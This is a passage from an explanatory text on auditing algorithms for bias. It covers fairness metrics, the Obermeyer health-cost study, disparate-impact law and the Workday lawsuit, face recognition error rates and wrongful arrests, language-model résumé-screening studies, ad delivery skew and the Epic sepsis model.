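The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the software makes no mistakes. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 0.17 while keeping its PPV at 0.6, for example, would require the software to miss 74% of the people in that group who reoffend, instead of 40%. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores with more than two levels.

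The formula also shows how much of the gap in Broward County came from base rates. If white defendants had kept their own base rate but had the same PPV and FNR as black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for black defendants. Most of the gap would therefore appear with any predictor that had the same PPV and FNR for both groups. The gap can still be harmful, and the formula does not explain why the base rates differ. The base rates are measured from new charges, which are a proxy for new offences. If the police are quicker to arrest black people for the same behaviour, the recorded base rate for black defendants is too high, and equal predictive values would not reveal the error because they are calculated from the same records.

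### Which measure should count

Supporters of equal error rates focus on the people harmed by mistakes. They argue that making high scores equally reliable for every group does not help a defendant who would not have reoffended if such defendants in his group are twice as likely to get a high score as those in another. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives a method for adjusting a predictor until its error rates match across groups. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that error rates are the more relevant measure because fairness concerns what the court does to a defendant, while predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about him.

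The opposing view is that scores should be calibrated, meaning that among people with the same score, the same share reoffend in each group. Without calibration, a judge who wanted accurate predictions would have to read a score of 7 differently for black and white defendants. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends calibration in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) with a thought experiment about coins. In one room, everyone has a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In another, half the people have coins that land heads 90% of the time, and half have coins that land heads 10% of the time. A predictor that knows each coin's true odds predicts heads whenever heads is more likely. It predicts heads for everyone in the first room, so its false positive rate there is 100%, compared with 10% in the second. Nobody has been treated unfairly, so Hedden concludes that unequal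 error rates do not by themselves prove unfairness.

The example works because the odds are known and undisputed, whereas a defendant's odds are estimated from records that may be unfair. Calibration is also too easy to satisfy. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a lender that ignores applicants' incomes and scores them by neighbourhood alone. The scores can be perfectly calibrated even as the lender turns away creditworthy people in poor areas, perhaps deliberately.

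Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to compare the consequences of different decision rules rather than require any of these statistics to match. In an earlier study of the Broward data, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated that equalising false positive rates while detaining the same number of people would increase violent crime by about 7%, because courts would release some higher-risk defendants and detain lower-risk ones. Victims of crime also belong to racial groups, so this increase is also a question of fairness. But the comparison assumes that courts use the score to decide whom to detain. A court that responded to a high score with reminders and transport to hearings, rather than jail, would do much less harm to people wrongly flagged as high-risk.

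The choice of measure therefore depends on what happens to people with high scores. False positives do the most direct harm when a high score leads to jail, but when it leads to extra help, as in the next case, the main concern is the people the system overlooks.

### Medical spending as a proxy for illness

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra nurses and easier appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The software used a year of insurance data, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. The hospital studied automatically identified patients in the top 3% of predicted costs for its programme.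 It referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could recommend them for the programme.

The researchers had the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. They also had the patients' medical records, which most auditors lack, so they could measure health separately from spending. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions and checked measures such as blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function.

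Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by repeatedly replacing the healthiest white patient above the threshold with the sickest black patient below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

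The software predicted spending accurately for both black and white patients with the same score, so an audit that compared its predictions with actual spending would have found little wrong. But black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that black patients had more trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, and that doctors may have treated them differently or earned less of their trust. Because black patients received less care for the same level of illness, the software underestimated their needs.

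To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models on the same kinds of data, changing only what each one predicted:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Changing the target to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of black patients. This is strong evidence that the proxy caused much of the disparity, since the data and the type of model stayed the same. Predicting chronic conditions is also imperfect, because undiagnosed conditions don't appear in the records.

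The researchers also approached the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. That result measures how the revised model ranked patients, not how many more people got care or whether their health improved.

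### Outcomes that nobody observes

Obermeyer and colleagues could observe the health of patients whom the software did not select, because those patients still saw their doctors. But employers and lenders usually don't learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job or whether a rejected borrower would have repaid the loan. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see.

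The program in the earlier example selected 48 of 120 women. If 36 of the 48 do well in the job and none of the 72 rejected women would have, the program rejected no good candidates. If all 72 would have done well, it rejected 72 of the 108 good candidates, or two-thirds. The employer's records are consistent with any share from zero to two-thirds. To estimate the share, many auditors assume that rejected people would have done as well as accepted people with similar files. That assumption fails if recruiters noticed something in an interview that they never wrote down.

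Differences in leniency between decision-makers can provide a better answer when cases are assigned more or less at random. In a court that assigns defendants this way, one judge may release 90% of them and another 70%. The lenient judge's cases show what happened to many people whom the strict judge would have jailed. To test a program, researchers can start with the people the lenient judge released and have the program pick the riskiest to jail, until only 70% of that judge's defendants would remain free. They can then compare the behaviour of those who remain with that of the people the strict judge released.

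*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated that using a program to decide bail in New York City could reduce failures to appear in court by up to 25% without jailing more people. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used decisions by judges in the same city to estimate how many black and white defendants would have misbehaved if released. It attributed about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to discrimination, and the rest to differences in risk that judges could legitimately consider. A program trained on such decisions could easily learn to repeat the discrimination.

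A bank or employer rarely assigns cases at random, but it could accept a small random sample of the people its system ranks low. It would lose some money on bad loans or wasted interviews, but it would learn whether the system was turning away good applicants, which it has a commercial reason to know.

### Disparate impact in US law

American law does not define discrimination by any one of these statistics. Disparate impact occurs when a rule or system that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intent. The US Supreme Court recognised it as a form of job discrimination in 1971, in a case about a power company that required diplomas and aptitude tests for jobs that did not need them. Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

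A claim has up to three stages. The worker must show that a particular practice caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by showing that an alternative with less impact would have served the employer equally well, and that the employer refused to adopt it. In the hospital case, a model that predicted chronic conditions would be such an alternative. Failing the four-fifths rule is therefore only evidence for the first stage, and an employer whose ratio is 0.67 may have done nothing illegal.

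The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job-discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC had also deleted its guidance on applying the law to hiring software.

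The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June 2026 that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The department argues that the guidelines push employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. Under its own standard, as Mondaq describes it, selection procedures would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary, with "no plausible job-relatedness". Few hiring programs would fail that test, since almost any pattern in the files of past employees is plausibly connected to the job. Former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated the ban on disparate impact as compatible with the ban on intentional discrimination, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that no other justice joined (Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*).

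Other agencies have followed. The OPM, which manages the federal workforce, removed the guidelines from its hiring rules, and the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). In October, the EEOC asked the White House to review its plan to withdraw the guidelines (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

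Another proposal, made by the EEOC (2026) in July, would end the reports in which large employers list their staff by race, sex and type of job. This may matter more for measuring discrimination. The reports don't include rejected applicants, so they cannot provide selection rates, but they help identify employers whose workforce looks very different from the local one.

None of this repeals the statute. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact because liability will outlast the guidelines. Workers can still sue, and states have their own laws. Connecticut, for example, has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair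 Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that disparate-impact law suits hiring software because it requires a screening device to measure what the job needs. Courts could still narrow that law. The Supreme Court has agreed to consider disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute, and its ruling could also affect employment cases (Law360, *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*).

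### Mobley v. Workday

As federal agencies withdraw, private lawsuits have become the main test of how the law applies to hiring software. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours.

Workday supplies software to employers and says that they make the hiring decisions. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to the software, but she dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. Workday had said that it does not recommend candidates,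 but Lin pointed out that one of its tools compares an applicant's skills with the job and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She needed only plausible allegations of a common practice at that stage, so her order is not evidence that the scores were biased.

In March 2026 Lin also held that federal age-discrimination law lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, although two federal appeals courts have held otherwise. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". That would help against a claim of intentional discrimination, but it does not rule out disparate impact. The hospital software also produced a racial disparity without using race. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools pick up medical leave and gaps in employment, which often accompany illnesses such as cancer.

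More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups, including black, female and disabled applicants. They say Workday's customers received more than 356 million applications through its platform in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026), or about one offer for every 13 applications. A long run of rejections is therefore weak evidence of discrimination by itself, since many applicants of every age must have had one.

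Workday's reply in November, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), shows how hard it can be to audit decisions from records. Workday argues that the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and that the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. It adds that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the case. Workday wants the court to split the age claim into individual suits, which few applicants could afford to bring.

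Workday also compares employers. The plaintiffs had applied to 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and to nearly 500 that had not, and they reported rejection or silence from both groups. This comparison proves little, because people join such a suit after being rejected. Even if the features doubled the rejection rate for older applicants, the plaintiffs would still report rejections from both groups. A useful test would check whether the gap in success rates between older and younger applicants at each employer widened after the employer switched a feature on. Graduation dates could give approximate ages, though many older applicants leave them out.

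Lin will hear both sides' motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software disadvantages anyone.

A suit against Eightfold AI, another hiring-software company, concerns access to the records. Job applicants allege that Eightfold collected unverified information about them from third parties and used it, without their knowledge or consent, to rank them by "likelihood of success". They rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people a right to see and dispute certain reports that others use to judge them, and they do not have to prove the scores were biased. If they win, applicants could obtain the scores, which are needed for an audit and which Mobley's lawyers have struggled to link to individual people.

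### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City tried to make employers produce this evidence without a lawsuit. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that score applicants, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

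The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination suit. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, so it would not address Mobley's age claim. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide differences between employers, just as combining jobs can.

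Few employers have published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have been complying with the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer that says a recruiter makes the final choice may conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders cannot tell such an employer from one that uses no software or one that ignores the law. The published ratios are probably better than average, since an employer with a poor result has good reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law does not cover it.

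Enforcement has depended mostly on complaints from applicants. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors who examined the same companies found at least 17 possible cases. The law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but these are unlikely to deter employers from violating it if they do not expect anyone to check.

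## Controlled tests for unequal treatment

An auditor with access to a hiring program can run a paired test on it without the employer's records. The auditor writes an application, makes a copy that differs only in the applicant's name, and runs both through the program. If the program accepts "Greg" and rejects "Jamal", the name caused the difference, because nothing else changed.

Records of decisions rarely show whether a name changed the outcome, because real applicants differ in more than their names. Paired tests, which submit the same application under different names, work better on software than on people because a program can process both versions without the first affecting the second. A recruiter who receives the same application twice will become suspicious, so researchers who test recruiters have to vary other details as well and compare averages.

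Only pairs with different results reveal a preference. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the first version passes, $c$ is the number in which only the second passes, and $n$ is the total number of pairs, then:

$$\text{gap in acceptance rates} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, the program accepts only Greg in 60 and only Jamal in 40. The gap is 2 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The gap also depends on how strong the applications are. If they are strong enough that the program accepts all of them, the gap is zero even if the name lowers Jamal's score.

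### Gender Shades

Skin colour is harder to swap than a name, so early tests of face software compared groups of similar photographs instead of true pairs. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They ran the portraits through three commercial products that classified faces as male or female, and found these error rates:

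| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

An overall error rate would have hidden most of this disparity. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. Being named in a public audit may therefore have pushed the three companies to improve.

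These figures are now historical. They measured how well software classified faces as male or female, which people often confuse with face recognition, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. But *Gender Shades* prompted the US standards institute, NIST, to start testing recognition software for differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

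### Face recognition

In a face search, software compares a photograph with a gallery of known people and scores each comparison for similarity. A false negative occurs when the person is in the gallery but the software misses them. A false positive occurs when the person is not in the gallery but someone else's photograph scores above a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

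NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test using a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions of the world. For each algorithm, NIST set the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery produced a false positive. At that threshold, one algorithm's false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or about 40%. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so the size of the disparity depends greatly on which product is used.

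Part of the 200-fold difference comes from the gallery, which contained more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and so offered more chances for a false match. Dividing by the number of people in each group leaves a difference of about 60-fold. NIST illustrates the effect of gallery size with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Suppose the software confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. The expected numbers of false matches per search are approximately:

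$$20{,}000 \times 10^{-5} = 0.2 \qquad\qquad 80{,}000 \times 10^{-7} = 0.008$$

In searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men, none of whom are in the gallery, about 200 women and 8 men would get a false match, although women make up only a fifth of the gallery. An error rate that looks negligible for a single comparison can produce many false matches in a large database. The formula doesn't apply to some products, because they don't compare the photograph with each person separately.

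NIST finds that differences between groups are much larger for false positives than for false negatives. Leading algorithms generally produce more false positives for women, for African and Asian faces, and for the old and very young. These differences appear even with good portraits. Bad lighting mainly causes false negatives, but very poor images can also cause false positives. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) shows that shrinking a photograph to 32 by 24 pixels can produce a high similarity score between two different people.

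In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm that police use to search custody photographs. National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches using photographs of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 images, with equal numbers from each ethnic group and sex. The make-up of the gallery therefore cannot explain these differences:

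| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate at a threshold of 0.8 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| False positive rate at a threshold of 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of people in the gallery whom the software found at 0.9 | 91% | 98% | 87% |

At the lower threshold, the false positive rate was 9.9% for black women and 0.4% for black men. This difference is not visible in the figure for all black people. The higher threshold removed the false positives, but the software then missed about 8% of the people it should have found.

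That trade-off has affected policy. Police forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. They were using version 5.5 of the software when version 5.9 was available, and the software's maker told Biometric Update that upgrades had significantly reduced bias. The government has since bought a different algorithm, which the laboratory found could search accurately at settings with no significant variation between groups (Home Office, *Summary*, 2025).

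### Wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches by March 2026. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen. Neither count can give an error rate, because some wrongly arrested people never learn that police used face recognition and nobody publishes a complete count of searches.

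Police investigations have traditionally used face recognition software without a similarity threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the gallery, everyone on the list is innocent, so the false positive rate is 100% for every group.

This is why a very accurate algorithm can still rank the wrong person first. In the British test without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, but everyone searched for was in the gallery. If police ran 100 searches and only 60 of the culprits were in their gallery, even perfect software would put an innocent person at the top of the list 40 times. That person would probably resemble the culprit, so a witness who then picked them out of a photo line-up would add little independent evidence.

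Police therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, and in several cases they had it or could easily have found it. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. In Kentucky, prosecutors dropped fraud charges against Alain Vizcay Osorio after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail alleges that North Dakota police had no evidence supporting the match (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026)). Police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated possible matches as enough for an arrest, according to McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026). One man arrested there lost $45,000, and a court separated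 him from his daughter (Payne, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026)).

Written rules have not prevented this. According to Osorio's complaint, the police department's policy treated face matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). British police run about 25,000 searches a month, and their rules require a trained operator and an investigating officer to check each match (Home Office's *Summary* (2025)). Yet inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match is not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

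Most of these arrests would not have happened without both a false match and a failure to check it, so the blame is as hard to divide as it was in *Benavides*. Better checking would probably prevent more of them than a better algorithm would, because checking also works when the culprit is not in the database. The algorithm has more influence than checking does over which innocent people police have to rule out. But even an algorithm that was equally accurate for everyone would put more black people on the lists of possible matches if police had photographed more of them.

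### Language models and job applications

Economists ran paired tests on employers long before language models existed. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of about 2 percentage points in callback rates between the two groups.

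*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) applied the idea to three text-matching models, which turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how similar they are. The researchers put different names on more than 500 résumés, compared them with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations, and checked whose résumés ranked among the closest matches. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85% of the tests and black-associated names in 9%. Men's names had an advantage in 52% and women's in 11%. These percentages show how often a group had an advantage, not how large it was, so a small but consistent advantage could produce the same figures.

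In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) altered details such as names in real applications for teaching jobs in a large US school district, then asked language models to assess the applications. The models' assessments differed moderately by race and gender, and these differences remained largely the same when the researchers changed the application materials or the wording of the task.

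More recent studies have often found preferences in the opposite direction. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applications for about 6,000 real job advertisements and asked for a one-word answer on whether to call each candidate. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the white-sounding name in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine significantly favoured black-sounding ones, although two of those nine results would not survive a correction for testing so many models. The table gives four examples:

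| Model | Race gap (percentage points) | Gender gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 in favour of white names | 1.9 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | 5.8 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 in favour of black names | 2.1 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias in models first overshot and then became more precise. That is plausible, but their evidence about older models comes from a single model. Other results don't fit a simple reversal. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés. The models generally rated women above equally qualified men but rated black men below white men. The differences would change a candidate's chance of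 being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

### Why the results disagree

The studies tested different kinds of software. Developers train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers, but text-matching models don't usually get that training. This may explain why Wilson and Caliskan found a consistent advantage for white names in the same period that newer chatbots began to favour black ones. An employer may use both, for example a text-matching model to find 200 promising résumés and a chatbot to rank them. The two biases could then partly cancel out or affect different applicants.

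*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that they gave women lower scores when the job advertisement used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness. "Communal" language, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed the penalty. The study also found that the main cause of the bias was stating the candidate's race or gender outright. Studies that do this may therefore find much larger effects than those that use only names, and real résumés seldom state either.

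More realistic tests can also change the result. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions not to discriminate removed bias in simple tests. But when they added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The differences favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, asked for a one-word answer and turned off step-by-step reasoning in OpenAI's newest models, though an employer might well leave it on.

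Researchers also choose different comparisons. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with identical nameless ones. One model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score when the résumé had a name, whether the name suggested a black, Hispanic or white person. Researchers could have missed this penalty if they had compared only black names with white names, or mistaken it for racial bias if they had compared only black names with no name.

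Taken together, the studies show that a racial preference found in one model, with one prompt, may disappear or reverse in another. They don't support a general claim that language models favour one race. An employer therefore needs to test the product it uses, with its own instructions and job advertisements, and repeat the test after each update.

### People who follow a biased recommendation

Many employers say that a recruiter makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this protects candidates from a biased system. In the study, 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI system whose racial preferences the researchers controlled. The main candidates were equally qualified, and their names and memberships suggested their race.

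People who had no AI help, or help from an unbiased system, chose candidates of each race at about equal rates. People helped by a system that favoured one race also favoured that race, up to 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes.

The participants were not choosing their own future colleagues, and they had little reason to doubt the system. Experienced recruiters might resist its recommendations more, though they have more applications to read and less time for each. The experiment still suggests that automation bias extends to hiring. Each recommendation can look reasonable on its own, and a recruiter who sees only a few candidates at a time may never notice that the system consistently favors the same group.

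### Who sees a job advertisement

Software can also affect who applies for a job. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook. They gave Facebook the same target audience for each job and let its software select who in that audience would see the advertisement. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% black.

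Facebook did not report users' race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which list it. They targeted white voters in some parts of the state and black voters in others, then worked out the audience's racial mix from where people saw the advertisements. They also swapped the areas to make sure location was not causing the difference.

The software could have been responding to users' behaviour, for example if men clicked on lumber jobs more often. To test this, the researchers made some images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still analyse the picture. The skew in delivery was much the same as with visible images, so Facebook's software was predicting who would be interested from the image itself.

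A further objection is that fewer women may be qualified for some jobs. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addressed this by advertising pairs of jobs with similar requirements. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and at Instacart, where most were women. Facebook showed the Instacart advertisement to a larger share of women than the Domino's one, while LinkedIn's delivery had no such skew.

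To settle legal claims, Facebook agreed in 2019 to stop letting advertisers target housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode. That didn't address the skew that Ali and colleagues had found, because they had not targeted their job advertisements at different groups. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to change how it delivered them. Its new system compares the people who have seen an advertisement with the people eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. Meta later extended the system to job and credit advertisements.

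Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the new system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* and found that it reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement allowed this because compliance depended on how evenly Meta delivered an advertisement, not on how many people saw it. A company can satisfy such a rule by advertising an opportunity to fewer men without advertising it to more women.

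### What a name can and cannot test

A paired résumé test measures the effect of a name, which can suggest class as well as race. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that people were less likely to recognise a name as black if it was more common among the children of highly educated black mothers. A test that uses only the most recognisable names may therefore measure a mixture of race and class. Discrimination against "Lakisha" is harmful whether it is based on race or class, but the result may not apply to a black applicant named Lauren. Using many names from different social backgrounds can help separate the effects of race and class.

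Language models are harder to test because their training data probably includes the famous experiments. Gao and colleagues used names from the 2004 and 2022 lists. A familiar name, or two near-identical applications in one prompt, could make a model respond as it would to a discrimination test rather than as it would to ordinary applicants. Presenting each application separately, as Gao and colleagues did, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Auditors can also use less obvious signals of race, such as a college or club, and check whether the result stays the same.

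A test of a model also leaves out the rest of the employer's hiring process, which can make a small bias matter more. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that a program scores one group a tenth of a standard deviation lower, on average, than another. If the employer interviews everyone above the higher-scoring group's median, it will interview 50% of that group and 46% of the lower-scoring group, a ratio of 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule. If it raises the cutoff so that only 1% of the higher-scoring group gets an interview, the ratio falls to about 0.76, which fails the rule.

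Changing the name also misses some kinds of discrimination. The hiring program that marks down career gaps would give Emily and Greg the same score if their résumés were otherwise identical, so it would pass every name test while ranking many women too low. An auditor could reveal the penalty by adding a two-year gap to one of two identical résumés, but would need the employer's records to work out how many more women than men it affects.

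## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

A hiring program can pass every test that changes only the applicant's name and still score women lower once an employer starts using it. Tests before release cover only the people and conditions that the tester chose. The people or conditions in actual use may differ, which researchers call distribution shift.

Suppose the electricity company tested its tampering-detection program on billing records from 2015, and nearly every customer it flagged was stealing. Ten years later, the same program, with its code unchanged, flags thousands of honest customers because they have solar panels and buy less electricity from the grid.

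Results can also get worse where tampering is rarer, even if the program is as good as ever at telling thieves from honest customers. Suppose it flags 90% of people who tamper and 1% of people who don't. In a district of 10,000 customers where 5% tamper, it flags 450 thieves and 95 honest people, so 83% of its letters are right. In a district of the same size where only 0.5% tamper, it flags 45 thieves and about 100 honest people, so more than two-thirds of its letters are wrong. A test in the first district would not reveal this problem.

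### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, which supplies records software to many American hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before outsiders published a large test of it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the figure in Michigan was 63%.

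Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of these (67%). It would still have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, about seven out of eight of them for patients without sepsis. Doctors had already spotted many of the real cases. Of the patients the model flagged, only 183, or about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

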